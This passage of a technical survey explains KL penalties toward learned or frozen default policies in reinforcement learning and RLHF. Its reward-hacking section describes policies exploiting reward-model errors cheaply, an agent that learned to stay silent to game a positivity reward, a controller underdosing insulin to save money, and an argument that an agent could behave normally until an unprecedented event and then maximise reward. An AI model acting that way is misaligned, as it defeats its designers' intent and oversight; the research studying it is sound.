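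*Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) separates the information that identifies a hidden condition, such as a robot's payload, from the information needed to act well under it. The representation need not distinguish two payloads that call for the same actions, but performance will suffer if the bottleneck is too tight to distinguish payloads that call for different ones. The paper's algorithm applies a bottleneck encoder to a short window of experience, and it matched or beat other methods on simulated robots with changing physics.

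*A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses when a policy trained on several tasks will work on a new one without further training. Part of the analysis is an explicit measure of task similarity, which compares the tasks' action distributions, rewards and dynamics and needs no trained encoder. On this view, compression cannot make a policy transfer between tasks that require different behaviour in situations the representation merges.

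The best recent evidence for the generalisation argument comes from *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025). People demonstrated tasks with part of their view hidden, and policies were then trained to copy them using the full images. The paper's theorem bounds the performance gap, and the part of the bound that comes from unseen tasks scales with √(I/m), where I is the information about the task that the demonstrator uses and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. The bound also includes a penalty if hiding part of the view makes the demonstrator worse at the task.

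In a maze game with 200 training levels, policies trained to imitate ordinary players and blindfolded players did about equally well on those levels. On new levels, only the policy that imitated blindfolded players kept improving. Extra data does not explain the difference. Blindfolded players produced more data because they took longer routes, averaging 52 steps against 29, but the policy that imitated ordinary players still overfitted in a smaller experiment that equalised the number of steps.

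The effect was even larger on a real robot inserting pegs into holes. A policy trained to imitate ordinary demonstrators on a square and a star inserted two new shapes in 20% and 17% of attempts. Hiding the hole from the demonstrators raised these rates to 100% and 96%. Adding moderate noise to their view instead gave 96% and 79%, while heavy noise made the demonstrators themselves fail often and removed much of the benefit.

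This supports the idea that behaviour which depends less on the task transfers better. It does not show that penalising the learner for the bits it uses will produce such behaviour, because no one limited the information these policies received. Blindfolded people also explore and recover from mistakes, so a policy that copies them learns to search. Learning to search could by itself account for much of the gain, especially since the theorem assumes a finite set of actions and so does not cover the robot.

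The Gaussian KL penalty has done less well in direct tests. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compared two kinds of bottleneck on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. Passing on only a small number of visual tokens, selected according to the instruction, raised average success from 83.2% to 97.0%. This does not limit the number of bits, because each token is a vector of real numbers. Adding the KL penalty to each visual token lowered success, with or without the token limit.

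*Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) replaced a Gaussian bottleneck with a noiseless one of the same shape and no KL penalty. Both versions learned the two robot tasks, and whether noise helped depended on the task. Neither comparison measures a train-test gap, but they suggest that a well-chosen narrow representation can be useful without a penalty per bit.

### Paying again for the same information

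A fixed prior has another drawback in tasks that unfold over time. Suppose the lead car is either cruising or slowing, each half the time, and switches at only one step in a hundred. Someone who knows its last state needs just 0.08 bits per step, on average, to learn its current one. But with a fixed prior, the objective charges an encoder at least 1 bit per observation for reporting the state reliably, because the prior doesn't take the last state into account. Over a thousand steps, the total charge is at least 1,000 bits, although the sequence of states contains only about 81 bits of information.

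Memory does not solve this by itself. Pacelli and Majumdar's recurrent encoder can carry information forward, but their penalty counts everything z reveals about the current state, including what the robot remembered. The penalty falls to zero only when every episode is in the same state at the same step, as happens after the lava robot hits the wall. Goyal and colleagues' agent can choose not to look, but when it does look, its penalty is not reduced for correctly predicting what it would see.

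An agent under a fixed prior can use fewer bits by ignoring parts of its observations, but not by predicting them, so it has no incentive to seek out situations in which its next observation would be easy to predict. The predicted prior in robust predictable control creates that incentive.

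## KL penalties toward learned default policies

A penalty for departing from a fixed prior applies to routine behaviour as well as unusual behaviour. To exempt routine behaviour, a designer can instead penalise the agent for departing from a default policy π₀, which receives some of the same inputs and learns alongside the agent. At each step, the penalty is λ times log π(a|x) − log π₀(a|x), where x is everything the agent has observed so far. The designer trains π₀ to predict the agent's actions by minimising KL(π‖π₀) over the situations the agent encounters. This training, known as distillation, is ordinary supervised learning and does not use reward.

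For a given default, the best policy is still the default reweighted by exp(Q/λ), as it was when the default ignored the state. But now the default can also depend on the state. If the default keeps a car in its lane, a policy that steers the same way incurs no KL penalty for steering, even though both depend on the camera at every step.

### Why the default must miss something

A default policy with the same inputs and capacity as the agent can learn to copy it, which reduces the KL penalty to zero and leaves only reward in the objective. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Distral* for an agent with a single task. They compare the scheme to trust-region methods, which penalise each update for moving far from the previous policy but still converge to a greedy policy. A default that lags slightly behind the agent similarly discourages sudden changes but puts no lasting constraint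 on the agent.

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, prevent the copying by withholding part of the agent's input from the default. Call the withheld part g, for goal, and the part that both policies receive d. The default can then do no better than match p(a|d), the agent's average action distribution over all situations with the same d. The expected log ratio splits as it did for the state-blind default:

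E[log π(a|d,g) − log π₀(a|d)] = I(A;G|D) + E[KL(p(·|d)‖π₀(·|d))].

The expected KL penalty is therefore an upper bound on I(A;G|D), the information about the goal that the agent's actions carry once d is known. The agent can use information in d without penalty.

Suppose a car receives a destination at the start of each trip, and its default policy receives the view of the road but not the destination. Between junctions, the penalty is close to zero. At a junction where half of all trips turn left, the penalty is 1 bit for either turn. Where three-quarters of trips turn left, the penalty is 0.42 bits for a left turn and 2 bits for a right turn, which is harder to predict without knowing the destination.

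The total charge also depends on whether the default has memory. Suppose there are eight equally likely destinations. A default that remembers the whole trip can narrow them down as the car turns. The best such default weights the policy for each destination by that destination's probability given the trip so far. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) derives this result for tasks in general. Without discounting, the expected total charge under this default equals the information that the route carries about the destination, which is at most 3 bits. Under a default without memory, the agent incurs a charge at every junction, so the total for a trip with ten evenly split junctions is 10 bits.

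### Distral

Distral applies the scheme to several tasks at once. Each task i has its own policy πᵢ, and all of them share one default, which receives the state but not the identity of the task. Besides the charge at rate λ, the objective includes an entropy bonus at rate η, so the best policy for task i is

πᵢ(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s)^(λ/(λ+η))·exp(Qᵢ(s,a)/(λ+η)).

MI-SARSA's policy has the same form, but its default does not depend on the state. If η = λ, a 100-to-1 preference in the default becomes a 10-to-1 preference in the policy, before accounting for any difference in reward. Teh and colleagues add the bonus because, if the agent solves an easy task first, the default and all the task policies can converge on that solution, and the agent can stop exploring before it finds any reward in the harder tasks.

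The basic algorithm alternates between improving each task policy by soft Q-learning, with the default fixed, and refitting the default to the pooled behaviour from all tasks. For larger problems, Teh and colleagues train all the policies together by gradient ascent. In their "two-column" version, one network computes scores for the default's actions, a separate network for each task computes corrections, and the task policy uses a weighted sum of the two. Whatever the default learns is immediately available to every task.

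"Distral: Robust Multitask Reinforcement Learning" first tested the alternating algorithm on a small grid with two rooms joined by a corridor, where each task had its goal in a different place. The default policy received the agent's position, previous action and previous reward. It learned to keep moving in the same direction along the corridor, which helps wherever the goal is. The Distral agent learned faster than one that learned a separate policy for each task.

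The main experiments used DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. The baselines were versions of A3C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside an estimate of its value. On eight mazes with fixed layouts, every Distral variant learned faster and reached a higher final score than all three baselines. One baseline had the two-column network but no KL penalty, so parameter sharing alone does not explain the gain. The variants without the entropy bonus learned fastest but had lower final scores than those with it. Distral also did better on four navigation tasks whose maps changed every episode.

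The eight laser-tag tasks had less in common. Some had fixed maps and others new ones, and some required the agent to jump. Distral clearly beat a single A3C agent trained on all eight tasks, but it did not significantly improve on the best baseline, which trained a separate A3C agent for each task. A shared default policy seems to help more when the tasks call for more of the same behaviour.

### Hiding the goal within one task

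Galashov and colleagues extended the idea from task labels to any part of the state. In most of their experiments with simulated bodies, the default received only proprioception (information about the body itself, such as joint angles), and not camera images or the positions of targets and boxes. It could therefore learn how to walk but not where to go. Their algorithm subtracts the KL penalty when it estimates Q, uses that estimate to improve the policy, and distils the policy into the default.

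Galashov and colleagues tested a ball with 3 actuators, a quadruped with 8 and a humanoid with 21. With the quadruped and the humanoid, the learned default policy sped up learning considerably on tasks with sparse rewards, which reward the agent only for reaching a goal. On tasks with frequent rewards, or with the ball, it helped little or not at all. They suggest that frequent rewards already guide the agent well enough, and that a simple body has few habits worth learning.

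Giving the default more information than proprioception helped in only a few tasks. In one, the quadruped had to push a box to a target, and the default benefited from knowing the box's position. In a task with a succession of targets, the log ratio was low while the quadruped walked between them and peaked near each target, where the quadruped had to stop and turn towards the next, as the bound implies.

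When Galashov and colleagues penalized the quadruped for departing from an older copy of its own policy, refreshed every 100 steps, it learned faster than the baseline. It learned faster still when the default policy received only proprioception. Slowing the policy's changes therefore accounts for some of the benefit, and hiding information from the default adds to it. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence made no significant difference, nor did putting the reversed penalty in the reward rather than only in the policy's loss. This suggests that the agent gained little from seeking out situations with a low penalty, at least in that task.

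Galashov and colleagues also trained an agent on the 30 tasks of DMLab-30, with 648 possible actions instead of the small set that researchers normally choose by hand. They compared a uniform default with three learned ones:

- a network that received the current image and the previous action but had no memory
- a recurrent network that received only past actions
- a single action distribution that ignored all inputs

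All three learned defaults beat the uniform one, and the simplest did surprisingly well. It gave forward movement a probability of about 70% and backward movement about 10%. The learned defaults didn't help with the usual hand-picked actions, which already favour moving forward. In this benchmark, then, the benefit came mostly from learning which actions were worth trying, and a default that ignored the state was enough for that.

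### InfoBot and its decision states

InfoBot, the baseline that always read the goal in the bandwidth experiments, starts from the information term and never trains a separate default policy. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, charge for I(A;G|S), the information that actions carry about the goal once the state is known. An encoder turns the state and goal into a random representation z, and an action head receives z and the state. The charge uses two bounds in a row:

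I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S) ≤ E[KL(p(z|s,g)‖q(z|s))].

The prior q could depend on the state, but in the experiments it is a standard Gaussian. The implicit default policy is what the agent would do on average if it knew the state but not the goal.

At each step, the update reinforces the chosen action in proportion to the later reward minus the later charges, and also changes the encoder directly to reduce the current charge. (The paper's formula for the modified reward adds the charge, but its objective and explanation both subtract it. Lu and colleagues' paper has the same slip.)

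In one test, agents trained in small mazes and then had to find an object in larger ones. InfoBot succeeded 81% of the time in the medium size and 61% in the largest, compared with 56% and 36% for an ordinary agent that received the goal. When the same networks were trained without the penalty (λ = 0), success fell to 44% and 24%. The penalty was therefore responsible for the gain, and the architecture alone did worse than the ordinary agent. InfoBot had learned to head straight from doorway to doorway, which worked well in these experiments because the agent could see a whole room at once.

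In states where the KL penalty is high, the right action depends on the goal. Goyal and colleagues call these decision states. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar, only the junction is a decision state, even though every route also passes through the squares below it. Van Dijk and Polani had used the same kind of information to choose subgoals in 2011.

InfoBot then turns the charge into a reward for exploring. After training on small mazes, Goyal and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a new policy in larger mazes on the reward

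rₜ + β·KL(p(z|sₜ,gₜ)‖q(z|sₜ))/√c(sₜ),

where c(s) counts visits to the state and β sets the size of the bonus. The new agent earns extra for reaching the places where the old one paid most. Dividing by √c(s) stops it from collecting the bonus at the same junction indefinitely.

The bonus helped more in larger mazes. In three-room mazes, the agent with this bonus reached the goal 90% of the time, slightly behind agents with a bonus based only on visit counts or a curiosity bonus, both at 95%. In five-room mazes, it reached the goal 85% of the time, against 54% for curiosity and 0% for visit counts. The count-based bonus is the same formula without the KL term, so the knowledge of decision states explains the improvement over it. However, InfoBot's encoder had already trained on two-room mazes, whereas the other bonuses cannot use earlier tasks. The bonus also depends on new mazes having decision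 states that look like the old ones.

### Behaviour priors with latent variables

Tirumala and colleagues call a default policy a behaviour prior and treat it as a distribution over whole trajectories. What it can learn depends on its inputs and network architecture. A default that receives only past actions can learn that movements should be smooth, while one that also receives the position of a box can learn to approach and push it.

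They studied this in a task where a four-legged robot had to move a box to one target and then walk to another. Each part earned a reward of 10, and completing both earned a bonus of 50. Most agents learned to walk to the target but never discovered the reward for moving the box. A default policy that received only proprioception helped by keeping the robot moving in a coordinated way, which made it more likely to find the full reward. The agent learned fastest when the default also received the box's position but not the targets'. On three further tasks, every learned default helped, but those with partial information did better than those with full information. Tirumala and colleagues note that the best choice of inputs depends on the task. For example, a default that has learned to approach boxes would be unhelpful if touching one incurred a penalty.

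The KL penalty can be too high if the default policy's distribution has the wrong form. Suppose the car steers to −1 or +1 at a junction, equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. A single Gaussian default cannot concentrate its probability around both values. The best one has its mean at 0, where the car never steers, and gives a penalty of 3.3 bits for a choice that carries 1 bit about the destination.

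Latent variables are one solution. Tirumala and colleagues extend their method to policies built from layers, where a higher layer chooses a variable z and a lower layer turns it into movements. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

KL(π(a|x)‖π₀(a|x)) ≤ KL(π(z|x)‖π₀(z|x)) + E[KL(π(a|z,x)‖π₀(a|z,x))],

where the expectation is over z drawn from the agent's higher layer. If agent and default share the lower layer, the last term is zero and the agent pays only for its choice of z. The shared layer can hold skills such as walking, and the charge then applies to decisions about where to walk. The default can also represent "left or right, but not straight ahead", because different values of z can lead to different turns.

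Later work also learns such priors from recordings. *Leveraging Demonstrations with Latent Space Priors* trains a prior over sequences of z on demonstrated movements, and separately trains a low-level policy to reproduce those movements from proprioception and near-term targets. On a new task, the prior regularises a high-level policy and provides sequences for it to explore. Bagatella (2022), in *SFP*, instead uses a prior that models only how actions tend to follow one another, regardless of the state. A prior trained on simple tasks can still help in complex ones by supplying some of the agent's actions directly, through a mixture of prior and policy.

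### Charging for the default's own complexity

Withholding inputs works only if the designer knows which ones to withhold. Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, give the default every input and charge it for its own description. Their method, MDL-C, replaces the default's fixed weights with a probability distribution ν(w), and chooses ν to minimise

E[KL(π\*(·|s)‖π_w(·|s))] + KL(ν‖p).

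π\* is the best policy for a task, π_w is the default policy with weights w drawn from ν, and p is a fixed prior over weights. The expectation is over tasks, states and weights. The first term is the extra code length needed to encode good behaviour using a code based on the default policy, and the second is the code length for the default policy's weights. These terms are L(D|H) and L(H) in the minimum description length principle.

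MDL-C computes the second term with variational dropout, which multiplies the weights by Gaussian noise and learns how much noise each can tolerate. The more noise a weight can tolerate, the fewer bits it takes to describe. Very noisy weights take almost none and contribute little, so the designer can remove them. The prior favours weights near zero, and training adds noise wherever this does not harm the default's predictions much. An input that rarely helps to predict the agent's actions therefore loses its influence. Too much noise early on can stop the default from learning at all, so in the continuous control experiments Moskovitz and colleagues phased in the complexity term between 70% and 80% of the way through training.

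When tasks arrive in sequence, MDL-C trains the agent on each new task with a penalty for departing from the current default policy. It then stores the resulting behaviour and refits ν to the behaviour from all tasks so far.

#### The guarantee

Let ℓₖ(ν) be the average KL divergence from the optimal policy of task k to a default with weights drawn from ν. Moskovitz and colleagues assume that each task has a deterministic optimal policy and that the default always gives the optimal action a probability of at least ε. Over K tasks, they then show that

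(1/K)Σₖ ℓₖ(νₖ) − (1/K)Σₖ ℓₖ(ν̄) ≤ (KL(ν̄‖p) + 1)·ln(1/ε)/√K,

where νₖ is the default in use at task k and ν̄ is the best single default in hindsight. So the learned default's average disadvantage shrinks as tasks accumulate, and it shrinks sooner if a simple default suits all of them.

This guarantee is weak in practice. No single loss can exceed ln(1/ε), so the bound improves on that limit only when K is larger than (KL(ν̄‖p) + 1)². For a default that takes 100 nats to describe, that means more than 10,000 tasks, while the sequential experiments had three or four. The bound also doesn't show that ν̄ is any good, since tasks with nothing in common have no good shared default.

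Another result relates the default's accuracy to the number of updates the agent needs on a new task. With four actions, the factor in the formula that depends on the default is 2 for a uniform default and 8/7 for a perfect one, which would account for a speed-up of at most 1.75 times.

#### Experiments

The discrete tests used FourRooms, an 11×11 grid with four connected rooms. The agent first trained with goals in two of the rooms, and then with goals in the other two. In another test, the input that had marked the rewarded location switched to marking the unrewarded one. Moskovitz and colleagues measured regret, the total shortfall compared with an optimal agent, after each change:

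| Agent | New goals | Reversed cue |
|---|---|---|
| MDL-C | 108,000 | 51,100 |
| Goal hidden from the default by hand | 123,000 | 76,900 |
| Entropy bonus, no learned default | 125,000 | 88,000 |
| Learned default with no constraint | 177,000 | 104,000 |

The standard errors run from 11,000 to 29,000, so MDL-C's lead over hiding the goal by hand could be due to chance. Its lead over the unconstrained default is much clearer. That default copied the agent almost exactly during the first phase, and the copied behaviour then hindered the agent. MDL-C's default learned to ignore the goal and the previous reward, and differed from the agent mostly at doorways, where the right direction depends on the goal.

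The continuous-control tests added MDL-C to soft actor-critic (SAC). Simulated walkers had to stand, walk or run, and carts had to balance a pole or swing it up. When the tasks came one after another, MDL-C learned the hardest one faster the more tasks it had seen. With an unconstrained default policy, the agent did well at swinging up the pole if the previous task had also been to swing it up, but never learned to do so if the previous task had been only to balance it.

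When the tasks alternated between episodes, MDL-C's regret was about 10% below SAC's on the walker and 6% below on the cart. The default policy stored only behaviour from high-return episodes, so it did not imitate early failures. Manually hiding only the task label gave no improvement over SAC on the walker. MDL-C had also learned to ignore several of the walker's velocity inputs. Also hiding these inputs closed only part of the gap between SAC and MDL-C, so the complexity penalty does more than select inputs.

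#### Habit and deliberation

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, by some of the same researchers, uses MDL-C as a model of the mind. The default policy represents habit, and the acting policy represents deliberate control. In one simulation, the agent learned to navigate to either of two goals, one of which came up more often. The default policy learned to ignore the cue showing which goal was current. After the control network was removed, the agent always went to the more frequent goal, similar to how patients with prefrontal cortex damage tend to drift to familiar destinations.

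In the Stroop task, people see colour words in coloured print and must either read the word or name the colour. The model was trained more on reading, and its default came to respond only to the word. The KL divergence between agent and default was highest when the model had to name a colour that conflicted with the word, which is also when people are slowest. Wu and Sims also link reaction time to departure from habit, but their habit is a single action distribution, whereas this default depends on the word. The comparisons with people are qualitative, so they show that the model can produce such effects but do not closely test it against rival models.

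### Planners and companion policies as defaults

A default policy can have at least as much information as the agent. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner as the default. The planner tests many action sequences in a learned model of the world and favours those with high predicted returns. It chooses the actions during training, while a learned policy suggests sequences for it to test. If the policy drifts from the planner's behaviour, the agent's value estimates become unreliable because they depend on actions with which the agent has little experience.

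PO-MPC penalizes the policy for departing from the planner, with the penalty weighted by λ. At λ = 0 the policy ignores the planner's choices, as in the earlier method TD-MPC2, and as λ grows it becomes a copy of the planner. In high-dimensional control tasks, Serra-Gomez and colleagues found that intermediate values learned faster and performed better than either extreme, and succeeded in some environments where both failed. Rerunning the planner for every update would take too much computation, and stored plans go out of date, so they also train a network to imitate the planner and use that as the default. The penalty pulls the policy toward the choices of a slower but better-informed planner. It does not bound how much the policy uses a hidden goal, since nothing is hidden from the planner.

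*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) trains two policies that serve as defaults for each other. One seeks positive rewards and the other deals with punishments, so the KL penalty pulls the reward-seeking policy towards actions that avoid punishment. Both policies receive the same state, but they remain different because each reweights its default by different values. In grid worlds and simulated robot navigation, the combined agent was safer and learned more stably than the baselines, with competitive task performance.

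### When a default gets in the way

The main danger of a learned default is that it can discourage exploration, as it did for the cart that never learned to swing up its pole. If the default gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, a policy that reweights the default will choose that action half the time only if the action's Q value exceeds that of the alternatives by 6.9λ, where λ is the penalty per nat. Early in a new task, the agent has not yet found the reward that would create such an advantage, and the default makes it less likely to try the actions that lead to it.

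The problem is worse when the default is nearly deterministic. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) points out that an infinite KL divergence discourages any behaviour the default rules out. A Gaussian default never gives an action zero probability, but the penalty can still become very large. If agent and default have the same standard deviation σ and their mean steering angles differ by 0.5, the divergence is 0.5²/(2σ²) nats, which is 0.5 nats at σ = 0.5, 50 nats at σ = 0.05 and 5,000 nats at σ = 0.005. At λ = 0.01 per nat, a divergence of 5,000 nats subtracts 50 units of reward at every step, which would overwhelm the reward in most tasks. The gradient on the mean grows at the same rate as σ shrinks, so a single update can change the policy far too much.

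Distillation can accidentally produce an overconfident default policy. A network trained to imitate a few consistent demonstrations can lower its loss by narrowing its action distribution, and the distribution may stay just as narrow in states where the network has no data.

Wang and Uchibe report a similar problem early in training, when their default policies became concentrated on poor actions and made learning unstable. They mix each default with a uniform distribution of weight ε. Every action then has a probability of at least ε/|A| under the default, so the penalty at any step is at most log(|A|/ε), or 5.3 bits with four actions and ε = 0.1. Teh and colleagues did something similar in their grid world by adding one imaginary observation of every action in every state before fitting the default.

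Unlike a frozen default, such as a pretrained language model, a default that keeps learning can also broaden as the agent finds new behaviour, provided the agent deviates far enough from the default to find it.

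## Pretrained language models as default policies

The most widely used default policy is a frozen language model. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt x plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually arrives once the response y is complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a network that developers train to predict which of two responses people prefer. In mathematics and coding, it often comes from a program that checks the answer. The default π₀ is a copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. It stays fixed, unlike a default that learns alongside the agent.

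The penalty for each token is λ times log π(yₜ|x,y₍<t₎) − log π₀(yₜ|x,y₍<t₎), where π is the new model and π₀ is the earlier one. Token probabilities multiply, so the log ratios add up to log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) for the whole response. In base 2, this sum is the number of extra bits needed to describe the response with the earlier model's code instead of the new model's. If the new model gives a response a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰ and the earlier one gives it 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the codes take 90 and 100 bits, and the log ratio is 10 bits.

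### The earlier model as a prior

If we treat the whole response as one action, the best policy is once again the reweighted default, with the reward r in place of Q:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/λ)/Z(x).

If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the reweighting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/λ). A model that solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts before reweighting would solve it 96% of the time at λ = 0.1 per nat, but 0.3% of the time at λ = 1.

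Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The earlier model is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior, which training approximates by minimising KL(π‖π\*). On this reading, the penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward. Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, so the model loses the variety it needs to be a model of language.

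Bai and colleagues found that reward in RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account does not yet explain this pattern. It arises, for example, if rewards under π₀ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, because reweighting then raises the average reward by exactly σ√(2KL), with KL in nats.

The penalty can also make learning more efficient. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that its algorithm's total shortfall grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas earlier bounds grew with the square root. However, the paper measures the shortfall on the penalised objective, and its bound is proportional to 1/λ, so the bound weakens as the penalty shrinks.

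### What a few bits can buy

If the default does something with probability p, a policy that always does it pays log₂(1/p) bits.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the default and keeps the one with the highest reward. To calculate its cost, let u be the fraction of the default's responses that a given response beats. For ordinary responses, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹ and log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is

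E[log(n·uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n−1)·E[log u] = log n − (n−1)/n nats.

Best-of-16 sampling uses 1.84 nats, or under 2.7 bits, for a whole response, which is about 0.005 bits per token over 500 tokens. The response it selects outscores a fresh response from the default policy 94% of the time. Best-of-1,000 sampling uses only 8.5 bits.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula, which many papers used as an exact value, is an upper bound. For example, with two equally likely responses, the KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula keeps growing with n. The error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely response, so the formula is nearly exact for long responses, which rarely repeat.

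### Reward hacking on a small budget

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Suppose the reward model gives its top score to responses with a fault that appears in one of every 16 default responses. Best-of-16 sampling then selects a faulty response 64% of the time, and a policy that always commits the fault needs only 4 bits. A small bit budget therefore protects only against faults that are very rare under the default policy.

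With some reward models, a policy can exploit errors while using few bits, even if those errors are rare under the default. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the default earns a reward above t with probability 1/t², so its reward exceeds a million once in a trillion responses. Raising this to once in 100,000 responses adds at least 10 to the average reward but uses only about 0.0002 bits. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would use 14 bits. With heavy tails, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward using arbitrarily few bits, while remaining no more useful than the default.

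With light tails, a small budget does limit the gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering λ can make the optimal policy's true quality as high as desired. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required 19 bits and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Their theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. It also doesn't apply to bounded rewards, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

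*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that also affects bounded rewards. A pretrained model imitates people, but its predictions can't rule out everything they would never do. If it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something no trusted person would do, the penalty for a policy that always does it is about 10 bits, although the policy's divergence from the trusted people is infinite.

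The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about people and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that people will behave as before until some unprecedented event, and will then maximise the agent's reward. No data from before the event can count against it. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises its reward incurs a total penalty of at most roughly the length of the extra program, however long it continues. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

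The paper's experiment used the language model Mixtral as the default policy. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral, and received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The policy's architecture capped the KL divergence from the default at 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) per episode. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start. After a few silent turns, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. GPT-3.5 preferred the default's conversations in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

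In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent just as often and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the agent uses few nats per token. The experiment covers one artificial task, and Cohen and colleagues say it supports parts of their argument but does not directly confirm the theorem.

One proposal is a more cautious default, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. With high probability, a budget for departing from this default is at least as strict as the same budget for departing from the demonstrator's policy. But no one knows how to compute such a default efficiently.

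### Charging for visited states

Another response is to penalise the policy for the states it reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an insulin controller whose reward favours saving money. The controller gives slightly less insulin than the default at each step, so its KL penalty on actions is small, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw et al. penalise the difference between how often the policy and the default visit each state and take each action there.

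They also replace the KL divergence with χ², which averages the probability ratio minus 1 instead of the log ratio, and so penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example above, χ² is about 100, although the KL divergence is close to zero. This matters because Kwa and colleagues say the weakness they found remains when the KL penalty applies to visited states. The χ² penalty no longer corresponds to a number of bits, but it guarantees that the true reward improves under certain conditions. If the training reward has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward under the default, the true reward improves whenever the training reward rises by more than 0.6√χ² standard deviations.

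In the glucose simulation, the default's true reward was −72,600. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, the best χ² penalty on visited states and actions gave −47,600, and training without a penalty gave −599,000. The penalty on visited states also did better in traffic, pandemic and grid-world simulations. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the coefficient with the best true reward, which a designer would not normally know. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalising visited states is equivalent to penalising actions. In the chatbot experiment, χ² scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a small difference compared with the variation between KL runs.

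### Which recipes keep the penalty

Stopping training early, like adding an explicit penalty, can keep a policy close to the default. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave more training reward at a given KL divergence but no more true reward, and that early stopping worked about as well.

Many recent recipes use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its usual objective includes a KL penalty towards a frozen model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this form for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Research projects from 2026 have made different choices:

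- *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, keeps the penalty at λ = 0.1 to preserve the starting model's abilities.
- *Learning When to Think* (2026) removes it because the model has to discover behaviour its starting version rarely shows, such as answering quickly.
- *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removes it because the policy and the frozen model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs.
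- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a penalty in its GRPO baseline, but for departing from the policy that generated the latest data. Without it, GRPO got worse during training when rewards were sparse. As with other lagging defaults, this sets no lasting limit on the policy.

These projects show that published research has no standard choice, but they provide little evidence of what the largest labs do. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that a policy trained without the penalty typically still stays close to its default, because training starts there and rarely runs to convergence.

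### Estimating the penalty

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, so algorithms estimate it from sampled tokens. The three common estimators are k1 = −log ρ, k2 = ½(log ρ)² and k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π₀/π for a sampled token. The k3 estimator has the same average as k1 because ρ − 1 averages zero, but it is never negative and usually varies less.

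An estimator can have the right average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. When k1 is part of the loss, its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise without pulling the policy towards the default. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 by training two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics:

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
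|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero average gradient, often unstable |
| k3 | Biased gradient, partial or complete collapse | Biased gradient, stable training |

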